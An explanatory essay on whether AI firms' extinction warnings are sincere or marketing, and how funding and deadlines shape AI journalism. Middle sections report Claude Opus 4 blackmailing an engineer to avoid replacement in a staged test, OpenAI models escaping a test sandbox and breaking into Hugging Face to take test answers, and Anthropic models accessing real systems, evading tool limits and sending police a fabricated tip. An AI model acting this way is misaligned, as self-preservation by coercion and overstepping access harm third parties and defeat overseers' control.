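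The suspicion that AI companies issue warnings for publicity predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. News outlets described the model in headlines as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The timing can support either view. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product in February, but it set up a profit-making arm in March and secured $1 billion from Microsoft in July. When the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement in 2023, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy.

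### The regulatory-capture charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known accusation about regulation in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

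Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, but Sacks was accusing Anthropic of wanting expensive rules because its smaller rivals could not afford them. A hypothetical safety rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million.

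Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected it and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. The text of the laws is better evidence than either side's statements. SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported in 2025, applies most of its requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups.

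Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, and safety advocates accuse Anthropic of doing so. The Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. After the September warnings, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard, and promised to make the states' role clearer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft did not contain such a standard.

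If Sacks and Mowshowitz are both right, Anthropic wants rules that would ruin start-ups without restraining Anthropic itself. Such rules could exist, but anyone making this argument would have to identify them in a particular bill.

### Why some people think the fear is genuine

The fear that AI could cause human extinction predates the AI companies' wealth. Nick Bostrom published the standard version of the argument in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 after disagreeing about its direction and approach to safety. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concluded after years of weighing corporate claims that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". He considered the theory that such warnings are marketing convenient for accelerationists in the White House and for rival companies.

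Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but thinks this makes the company's mission hypocritical. Shapira argues that if the people who fear AI most are willing to build it, everyone else will think it is acceptable to build it too.

Many people with no AI product to sell share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, is one of them, and around half of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, also believes the warning, and told the Associated Press that he had counselled Jacob Coxon before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But he distrusts the companies, and thought their new talk of safety was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. Campaigners have their own interests, including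 donations and attention, but they don't profit if fear of AI helps sell chatbots.

The timing of Evan Hubinger's statement is harder to interpret. He put the risk of extinction above 10% when Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could have valued it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that people widely saw the remark as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. He had also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is some evidence against the marketing explanation.

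The sale went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The result can't show whether the remark helped, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without it. Someone determined to call the remark marketing could do so whatever the price, by saying that it had either worked or backfired.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but thinks their alarm can still act as salesmanship. If he is right, proving that they were sincere would not answer the complaint about publicity.

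### What a motive can prove

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker announces that it is. If the company would say so 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 30% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to about 43% (0.18 ÷ 0.42). If the company wants attention enough to say so 90% of the time either way, your estimate should stay at 20%. A motive can thus make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning would be a reason to feel safer only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger.

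Reassurances from the AI industry need the same scrutiny as its warnings. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told President Trump that there had been too much alarmism about AI, but Nvidia sells AI chips and would lose sales if AI development slowed.

A company's conduct says more than its motives do.

| What to look at | More likely if the warning is sincere | More likely if it is promotion |
|---|---|---|
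| Cost | The company gives up speed or sales | The company warns and carries on |
| Audience | Investors and the public get the same account | The public hears about danger, and investors hear about an advantage |
| Detail | Reports include the company's own mistakes | Reports dwell on how capable the product is |
| Checking | Outsiders can investigate and publish freely | The company chooses its examiners and their terms |

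AI companies' actions are mixed evidence of whether their warnings are sincere. OpenAI gave something up when it paused training, and Anthropic did too when it refused to lift some restrictions on how the US Department of Defense uses its models. That refusal led to a legal battle with the White House. But in February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate.

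Anthropic warns the public that AI systems that help to build better ones could escape human control. In the document it filed before the share sale, it presented the same process as a possible competitive advantage, describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its chatbot, Claude, helps to build the next. Both descriptions could be true, since a process can be profitable and dangerous, but a reader who saw only one would have a very incomplete idea of what the company believes.

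Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, observed that the companies were promising to set their own auditing rules and choose their own evaluators, not asking for more oversight from that centre. Stosz now works for Transluce, one of the organisations that could do such work, so he also has an interest in who does the evaluating.

None of these signs is conclusive. A worried company may keep building because it thinks a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, which is how many at Anthropic justify their work. The signs also only help to judge whether a warning is honest, and an honest warning about the future can still be wrong.

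### The blackmail test

The most famous test result in the dispute comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes safety tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and was published when the models were released that May. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

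Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had more choices, it strongly preferred to defend itself by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers.

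TechCrunch wrote in its headline that the new model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline, and the BBC wrote in its own that an AI system resorted to blackmail if told it would be removed. Neither headline mentioned a test, and TechCrunch's could give the impression that real engineers had tried to switch Claude off and been threatened. Both articles explained the fictional company further down, so the reporters had understood the document. But people who read only the headlines missed that nobody had been blackmailed and that the researchers had deliberately removed the milder options.

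The 84% is also the share of runs of one scenario, not of conversations with the public. If something like that scenario came up once in ten million real conversations, and Claude behaved as it did in the test, it would attempt blackmail in about one of every 12 million conversations. A crash test can reveal a serious defect in a car even though it doesn't measure how often cars crash. Similarly, the blackmail test showed that a model Anthropic was preparing to release could, without being told to, threaten a person to avoid replacement.

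The shortened version persisted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, whose headline again gives no sign that the threats came from an experiment. The article reports that Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If Anthropic is right, frightening stories about AI helped cause behaviour that then became another frightening story. The explanation is also rather convenient for Anthropic because it blames internet text, although Anthropic chose what text to train Claude on.

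Gulf News reports that Anthropic now claims to have removed the behaviour completely from newer models. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog reports only "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests. Passing a well-known test offers limited reassurance, since a model could learn to avoid blackmail and still misbehave in other ways. The researchers have moved on to less sensational cases, such as an AI agent that alters records or hides a change to a program.

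As publicity, the test has had mixed results for the company. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* praised Anthropic for its openness and said most other AI developers would have preferred to keep quiet. It added that other researchers had reproduced the behaviour in other models, but that no cases were known outside such experiments. Eighteen months after the test, a hostile column in The Blaze, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), cited the 84% as a reason why Anthropic had no business lecturing America about responsible AI. Wilcox did say that the test was simulated and extreme, which the early headlines did not. Because opponents quote unflattering results, companies have a reason not to publish them.

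### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intrusion into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data, is much better evidence than a forecast or a staged test because it was a real event with a victim. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had caught an attack carried out from start to finish by an AI agent. The company did not yet know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

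OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of software, got online, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to take them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the problem.

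The same post promoted OpenAI's products. It described the incident as "unprecedented", mentioned "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart comparing models' hacking ability, and encouraged security teams to apply for access. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone on sale earlier that month. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also used the post to promote his own cause, saying the incident proved his company's long-held belief in open AI. This promotion does not change the fact that the break-in happened.

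OpenAI's account also needed checking. In its post, OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the company did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed something odd without realising where it had led, but they give very different impressions of how closely OpenAI was watching.

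Many reports said the AI had "gone rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the idea to OpenAI, although the word "rogue" does not appear in the company's post. Ball objected that the phrase made the model sound like a serial killer. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. On this account, the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

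Mitchell is right that people made those decisions, and the word "rogue" obscures that, much as one would expect from Bode's argument. But a safety advocate would not be much reassured by an off switch that nobody thought to use. OpenAI had also tried to block internet access, and the models got around the block by exploiting a flaw the company didn't know about. A fair headline would have needed to cover both the company's failure and the models' unexpected ability.

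Brett Neely said NPR was slow to see how grave the incident was because the details came out in pieces, and the dates support this. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged questions at a meeting with journalists on 23 July because the company was still investigating. OpenAI released more details on 28 and 29 July. It published its technical report on 26 August, alongside the findings of two independent research organisations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found gaps in what OpenAI had disclosed. But the most important fact, that an AI system had escaped a test and broken into another company, had been public since 21 July, and an editor could see from that alone that this was a major story.

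### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement and found similar cases. On 30 July it said several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. It said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

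The search behind that announcement covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests and missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case from January and described a new search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that no model had decided to break out. The word "rogue" would have obscured this important difference from the OpenAI case. Even so, one of the models attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

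Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

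Philadelphia's police department made its own statement about a false tip on an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had sent it on 18 July. Anderson (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that Claude was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. Claude's instructions had not forbidden it to submit forms.

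The police said the tip had gone into the spam folder, but called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The dates in AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) show that Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. The tip was seven weeks old when Anthropic reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. That statement may well be accurate, because a junk message is less serious than hacking, but Anthropic was judging the severity of its own incidents.

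AFP's headline was accurate, unlike the early headlines about blackmail, because the model really had sent a fake tip to the police. The story is also hard to call marketing, because it made Anthropic look careless, and a small model that sends false information to a murder inquiry doesn't make its maker look powerful. Voluntary reports of this sort are fairly good evidence of candour, but such reports may soon be weaker evidence because, according to AFP, the White House has since required AI companies to report these incidents and fix the causes.

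### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

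The signatories include people from nearly every side of the dispute. Nate Soares and Roman Yampolskiy expect superintelligence to be catastrophic. Guillaume Verdon, who writes as "Beff Jezos", wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Gary Marcus says AI is not going to kill everyone, and Émile Torres considers extinction talk part of a harmful ideology. They could all sign because the statement leaves open whether Anthropic's warnings are true. Signatories can call the company reckless for ignoring the warnings if they believe them, or dishonest for using them to sell AI if they don't. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition disagreed "on almost everything" except the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

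*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' main charges, which are that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark accuses the company of warning in public while boasting to investors "in private". Anthropic's prospectus is public and contains much the same boast, so the contrast is less hidden than he suggests.

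The organisers were seeking publicity too. They chose a punning title and a date on the eve of the largest share sale on record. The Center for AI Safety is also hardly neutral on lobbying in California, where it helped draft SB 1047. Reporters could still check the charges. The change to the pause policy is on record, and whether the lobbying claim is true depends on what Anthropic asked legislators to change.

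Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, and its replies to earlier criticism address only part of the statement. A spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and Cimino defended its draft bill. Neither explained in those replies why the company gave up its promise to pause.

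## How do deadlines, access, funding and complaints shape the reporting?

To check an AI company's warning, a reporter needs time, technical knowledge and people inside the company who will talk. Most newsrooms are short of all three. They are also short of money, and some of the funding available to them comes from AI companies or from donors who fear AI. A lack of time and staff makes reporters depend on company announcements. Outside funding seems to influence which subjects reporters are assigned to more than what they write.

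### Deadlines

AI companies release new models and features so often that reporters rarely go back to old ones, Marisa Porto of the University of North Carolina says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. It takes months to learn whether a product worked, whether people adopted it and whether it solved a problem, and by then, Porto says, "we've often moved on to the next new thing". A story can lose its value by arriving a day late, and newsrooms in financial trouble can't spare people for slower work.

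Felix Simon, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and to concentrate on big releases while underestimating the effects AI already has. In 2023 he described AI news as a "hype cycle" in which a new technology raises wild expectations, the media present it as leading to utopia or dystopia, and more careful coverage appears months later. If he is right, most of what people read about a development is written before reporters understand it well.

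Deadline pressure can make coverage too enthusiastic or too alarmed, depending on what has just happened. A reporter with two hours to write a story repeats the company's performance figures after a launch, or the warning itself after someone issues one. In September 2026, news outlets reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction within a day, but the clearest newspaper account of why a machine might turn against people took almost three weeks to appear.

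Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for The Atlantic, adds a social cause. Reporters follow the same people online, see the same posts and converge on the same story, which then feels as if everyone is discussing it. He wants journalists to concentrate on what AI can do now, not on hypotheticals. That would make stories about product launches less credulous, but it would also rule out most reporting on extinction, because human extinction can only be reported as a hypothetical.

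Porto, Simon and Warzel are relying on their own observations rather than counts. The 2018 British study supports them on where stories come from, since it found that nearly 60% of AI articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A researcher could easily test the claim about missing follow-up by taking 100 product launches and counting how many outlets wrote about each product again a year later.

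### How many reporters cover AI?

An often-repeated estimate is that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting fellows of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. Shakeel Hashim, who worked at Tarbell, made the estimate, and a colleague there cited it in *The Case for Journalism on AI*, published early in 2025 on a forum for effective altruists.

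The estimate deserves some suspicion, since the post was recruiting for Tarbell and a small number makes the need look greater. It also depends on whether a business reporter who writes about Nvidia every day counts as an AI reporter, and it is nearly two years old. In a November 2025 review of Tarbell as a charity, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the field needed more investment, because there was more technology reporting every day.

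Tarbell had 16 fellows in 2025. If the estimate were right, this one nonprofit would have increased the number of full-time AI reporters worldwide by 80%. Even if there were several times more reporters than estimated, a single funder could noticeably affect the beat.

Small desks have to choose what to cover. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising pitch on Manifund, argues that even a technology desk that follows AI closely will put model releases and funding deals ahead of slower trends, and that coverage of technical research and Chinese policy suffers most. The pitch was written to raise money, but its account agrees with Porto's.

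Marius Hobbhahn offers some evidence that reporters who prepare make fewer mistakes. He wrote that the Tarbell reporters who contacted him were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but had read the paper, asked about its weaknesses and made far fewer factual errors. Hobbhahn was recommending a $10,000 grant to Tarbell at the time, but people quoted in an article are well placed to know whether it describes their work accurately.

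### Who will talk

Companies decide which reporters can interview their executives, see a model early or have an engineer explain it. A reporter who annoys a company can still write about it but may lose this access, which gives reporters a reason to be gentle and companies a lot of influence over the coverage. Chief executives supplied almost half of the commentary in the articles CARMA analysed in early 2026, but executives would be quoted often even if no reporter feared losing access, so the figure can't show that this fear changes what reporters write.

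On extinction risk, access can instead favour alarm. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz discusses interviews in which the research group Palisade asked current and former employees of AI companies about existential risk. He writes that most such interviews are with former employees because companies discourage current ones from discussing the subject, mainly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic.

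Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 100 of them are very worried. Ten of the 100 resign and talk to the press, and the other 990 researchers keep quiet. Every insider a reporter can quote is then very worried, even though only a tenth of the researchers were. The quotations would be the same if 600 of the 1,000 were very worried, so readers can't use interviews with people who left to work out how common the worry is.

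Mowshowitz thinks the silence counts against the theory that warnings are marketing, because a company that wanted to spread fear would not stop its worried employees from speaking. This is partly persuasive, but a company might want its chief executive to publish a polished essay on danger and still not want engineers making unscripted comments about it. The silence is also incomplete, since Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton all worked at Anthropic when they publicly backed Jacob Coxon.

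Some reporters have close personal ties to the AI industry. Casey Newton, who presents the podcast *Machine Gods* with Kevin Roose, has a fiancé who works for Anthropic. He reminded listeners of this in an episode that NPR (2026) broadcast after the November midterm elections, before making fun of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, for renaming data centres "compute campuses". Listeners who know about the relationship can take it into account, though it doesn't make the joke unfair.

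### The Tarbell Center and its donors

Tarbell began in 2022 and mainly places reporters in newsrooms. Its fellows train for three months and then work at an outlet for nine, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Tarbell pays fellows $75,000 to $120,000 and senior fellows up to $135,000, compared with the $50,000 it offered in early 2025. TIME, Bloomberg, NBC News, The Verge, the Guardian and the Los Angeles Times have all taken fellows.

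Manifund's database of AI safety grants lists $26.0 million in donations to Tarbell by autumn 2026, of which Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million, or 89%. The foundation, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a major funder of effective altruism and AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, another funder of AI safety work, gave $2.1 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, gave $150,000.

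In October 2026 Tarbell announced larger grants for whole newsrooms and programmes. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) broke the news and described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that this was a big change, since Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years. The first two of the larger grants were $480,000 to *Machine Gods* and $250,000 to NPR's Power and Influence team.

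### OpenAI complains to NBC

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story was the Future of Life Institute. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. NBC then added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

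OpenAI's objection was fair, because the institute was a party to the dispute and readers would want to know that it had helped fund the programme paying the reporter. Its contribution was small, at about 0.6% of the donations in Manifund's list, though it was a somewhat larger share of the total at the time. None of this shows that the legal threats didn't happen. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. He said that fellows and their newsrooms had total autonomy and that Tarbell never directed assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company also told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows, but they would not discuss the arrangement on the record.

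Tani thought fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some critical of Anthropic or positive about AI, but that editors might think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with "an ideological point of view". His employer, Semafor, had taken on a Tarbell fellow that year and ended the agreement after a few weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

Around the same time, the conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* went further and argued that the donors were buying coverage that amplified their fears. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. Fellows had also written about deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and data centres' energy use. Only a handful of articles discussed AI's benefits.

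The review has no comparison group, so it can't show that the donors made a difference. Other AI reporters write about these subjects too, and about 40% of the articles in Allaham and colleagues' large sample mentioned a harm. Several of the topics, such as bigotry and energy use, matter more to present-harms critics than to the people who fund Tarbell. A better test would compare fellows with colleagues on the same desk.

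### Influence without interference

Even that test would miss the most likely effect of the money. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a year about AI, ten of them on safety at the leading companies. A donor pays for an extra reporter, who writes 40 more, half of them on safety. The share on safety rises from 10% to 21% (30 of 140), although nobody has pressured an editor or changed an article. The donor has changed what readers see, even if the new articles are excellent and the paper had been neglecting the subject.

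Tarbell's recruiting material is fairly open about wanting journalism to have an effect. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, says journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies accountable. *The Case for Journalism on AI* credits articles with changing policy, including a 2023 Financial Times essay that reportedly helped to create Britain's AI taskforce. The same post warns that journalism is not advocacy and should start from questions instead of answers. Tarbell says on its website, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

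According to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), Tarbell's priorities for the new fund include lobbying, incidents and the conduct of leading AI companies, but also AI's "transformative potential", the labour market and China. Fortune, one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms, published one of the sharpest complaints that Coxon had offered no evidence. The Examiner pointed out that The Argument, a magazine that took $1 million from Open Philanthropy, ran a favourable review of a book on human extinction from AI. The magazine also ran the poll finding that hardly any voters treat AI as a top issue, a result unhelpful to campaigners on AI risk.

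The best study of whether grants make reporters soften their coverage concerns a different funder, the Canadian government. Chris Arsenault of Western University surveyed reporters whose jobs the government pays for through a programme that has cost more than C$128 million since 2019. Renton Reporter's *Canadian research finds that, no, government support doesn’t skew news* (2026) says none of them could name a story they had dropped or reframed because of the money, but advertisers had interfered at some small papers. About two-thirds of the reporters worried that the grants might look like a conflict of interest.

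These were mostly reporters at small-town papers describing their own behaviour, and people don't always notice when they avoid a subject. A government that funds local news in general also has less interest in any one beat than a foundation that pays for coverage of the risk it exists to reduce. The American Press Institute's *Guiding principles for nonprofit newsrooms* treats grants like the foundation's as a special case and recommends that newsrooms review them before accepting.

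Brett Neely, who supervises the NPR team that won the grant, told NPR that the network often takes foundation money for particular subjects and always insists on full editorial independence. "We don't show them our work," he said. Roose likewise said that Tarbell had not interfered when Newton's newsletter, Platformer, worked with it. Both statements come from people who received the money, though they would also know whether a funder had interfered.

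Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. A firewall can also prevent reporters from disclosing a conflict of interest because they don't know about it, as Semafor found in 2026. TheWrap's *The Real Cost of Semafor's $100,000 Speaker Booker Conflict* reports that the company paid a firm run by Jason Miller, an adviser to President Trump, to recruit guests for a conference. Another of Miller's firms was working for Paramount, and Semafor's reporters covered Paramount without knowing that their employer was also paying Miller. There is no evidence that he influenced a story.

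### Money from AI companies

AI companies have given news organisations about as much as Tarbell has received. The table puts the main grants side by side.

| Programme | Money from | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center, since 2022 | Mostly Coefficient Giving | $26 million | Reporters and programmes covering AI |
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | OpenAI | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | AI tools for nonprofit local news |
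| American Journalism Project, 2026 renewal | OpenAI | $5 million or more | More of the same |
| Lenfest Institute, 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | AI engineers and tools in local newsrooms |
| Washington state fellowship, 2026 | Microsoft, the largest donor so far | $500,000 | Local reporters |

The companies' total is about $25 million, but at least $10 million of that is credit for their own products, which costs them less than its face value. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* describes typical uses. The Philadelphia Inquirer was building a conversational search tool for its archive, and The Seattle Times wanted help selling advertisements. The Lenfest Institute's *What works best for AI experimentation in newsrooms* reports that the programme has put AI fellows in 11 newsrooms. The investigative outlet ProPublica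 has also joined.

Very little of this money pays anyone to write about AI, so it is less likely than Tarbell's funding to change how many stories a subject gets. But a newsroom that uses OpenAI's tools to sell advertising and search its archive has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and its staff may come to see AI mainly as a useful product. Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property, told Axios (*OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026) that the partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society", so the company expects them to help its reputation.

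Microsoft's gift to the Washington state fellowship is closer to Tarbell's model, because the fellowship pays reporters. Kent Reporter's *More details, and friction, around Washington news fellowship* (2026) says the fellowship will place reporters in all 39 of the state's counties and that its organisers won't influence coverage. A fellow could easily be covering a dispute over a data centre in Microsoft's home state.

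OpenAI also trains future reporters. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for students and staff at two leading American journalism schools. It has also given training at several journalism conferences and supported a programme that has served more than 165 newsrooms worldwide.

Licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use a publisher's articles, give larger outlets a financial tie to the industry. Axios reported in 2024 that OpenAI had signed more of them than any other big AI company, mostly with national outlets. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed one with OpenAI in May 2024. TIME, which has also had four Tarbell fellows, did the same the following month.

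Other publishers are suing AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of training their models on millions of its articles without permission. A publisher in that position gains from stories that show chatbots copying or replacing journalism, but nothing obvious from stories about extinction, which have no bearing on who owns an article.

The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive interview with Coxon, who was accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility. It probably wouldn't have done so if licensing deals controlled coverage. One story can't rule out subtler effects, such as editors not assigning a dull investigation. But coverage of AI became much more negative between 2025 and 2026, so company money evidently hasn't bought favourable coverage across the press as a whole.

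Reporters also have grievances that grants are unlikely to settle. Alex Mahadevan, who trains journalists to use AI at the Poynter Institute, said in WUWM's *Why some journalists are adding AI to their toolkit* that journalists distrust AI tools partly because social media companies had already "pulled the rug out from under journalism". AI companies then trained their models on reporters' work, and outlets that charge readers probably regard this as theft. Many journalists therefore write about an industry they think has robbed them and may replace them. That could make them slow to report AI's benefits and quick to dismiss extinction warnings as another sales pitch.

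### Influencers and political groups

Some of the people trying to change opinion on AI bypass newsrooms. In 2026 a marketing agency offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz a place in a campaign for Build American AI, a nonprofit that promotes the American AI industry. Lorenz reported in Wired that agencies were pitching deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Lorenz's article and identifies who was paying.

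The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises Wired's findings. At first, influencers praised American AI in ordinary posts about family routines and productivity. Later, the agencies suggested scripts about China for influencers to deliver while cooking or looking after children. Some posts were labelled as advertising but didn't make clear who had paid. Some creators refused because they didn't want to turn their home life into political messaging.

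Build American AI is part of the network of Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections). The super PAC's donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but Build American AI does not have to name its own. It has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect their details, or roughly a dollar a name. One advertisement included the line "Congress must act now", which a worried viewer might have taken as a call for stricter rules.

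Transformer also has an interest here. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* explains that Tarbell publishes it, mainly with money from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's article does criticise the other side too. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards, says it is fighting "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, then worth $380 billion, which gave $20 million.

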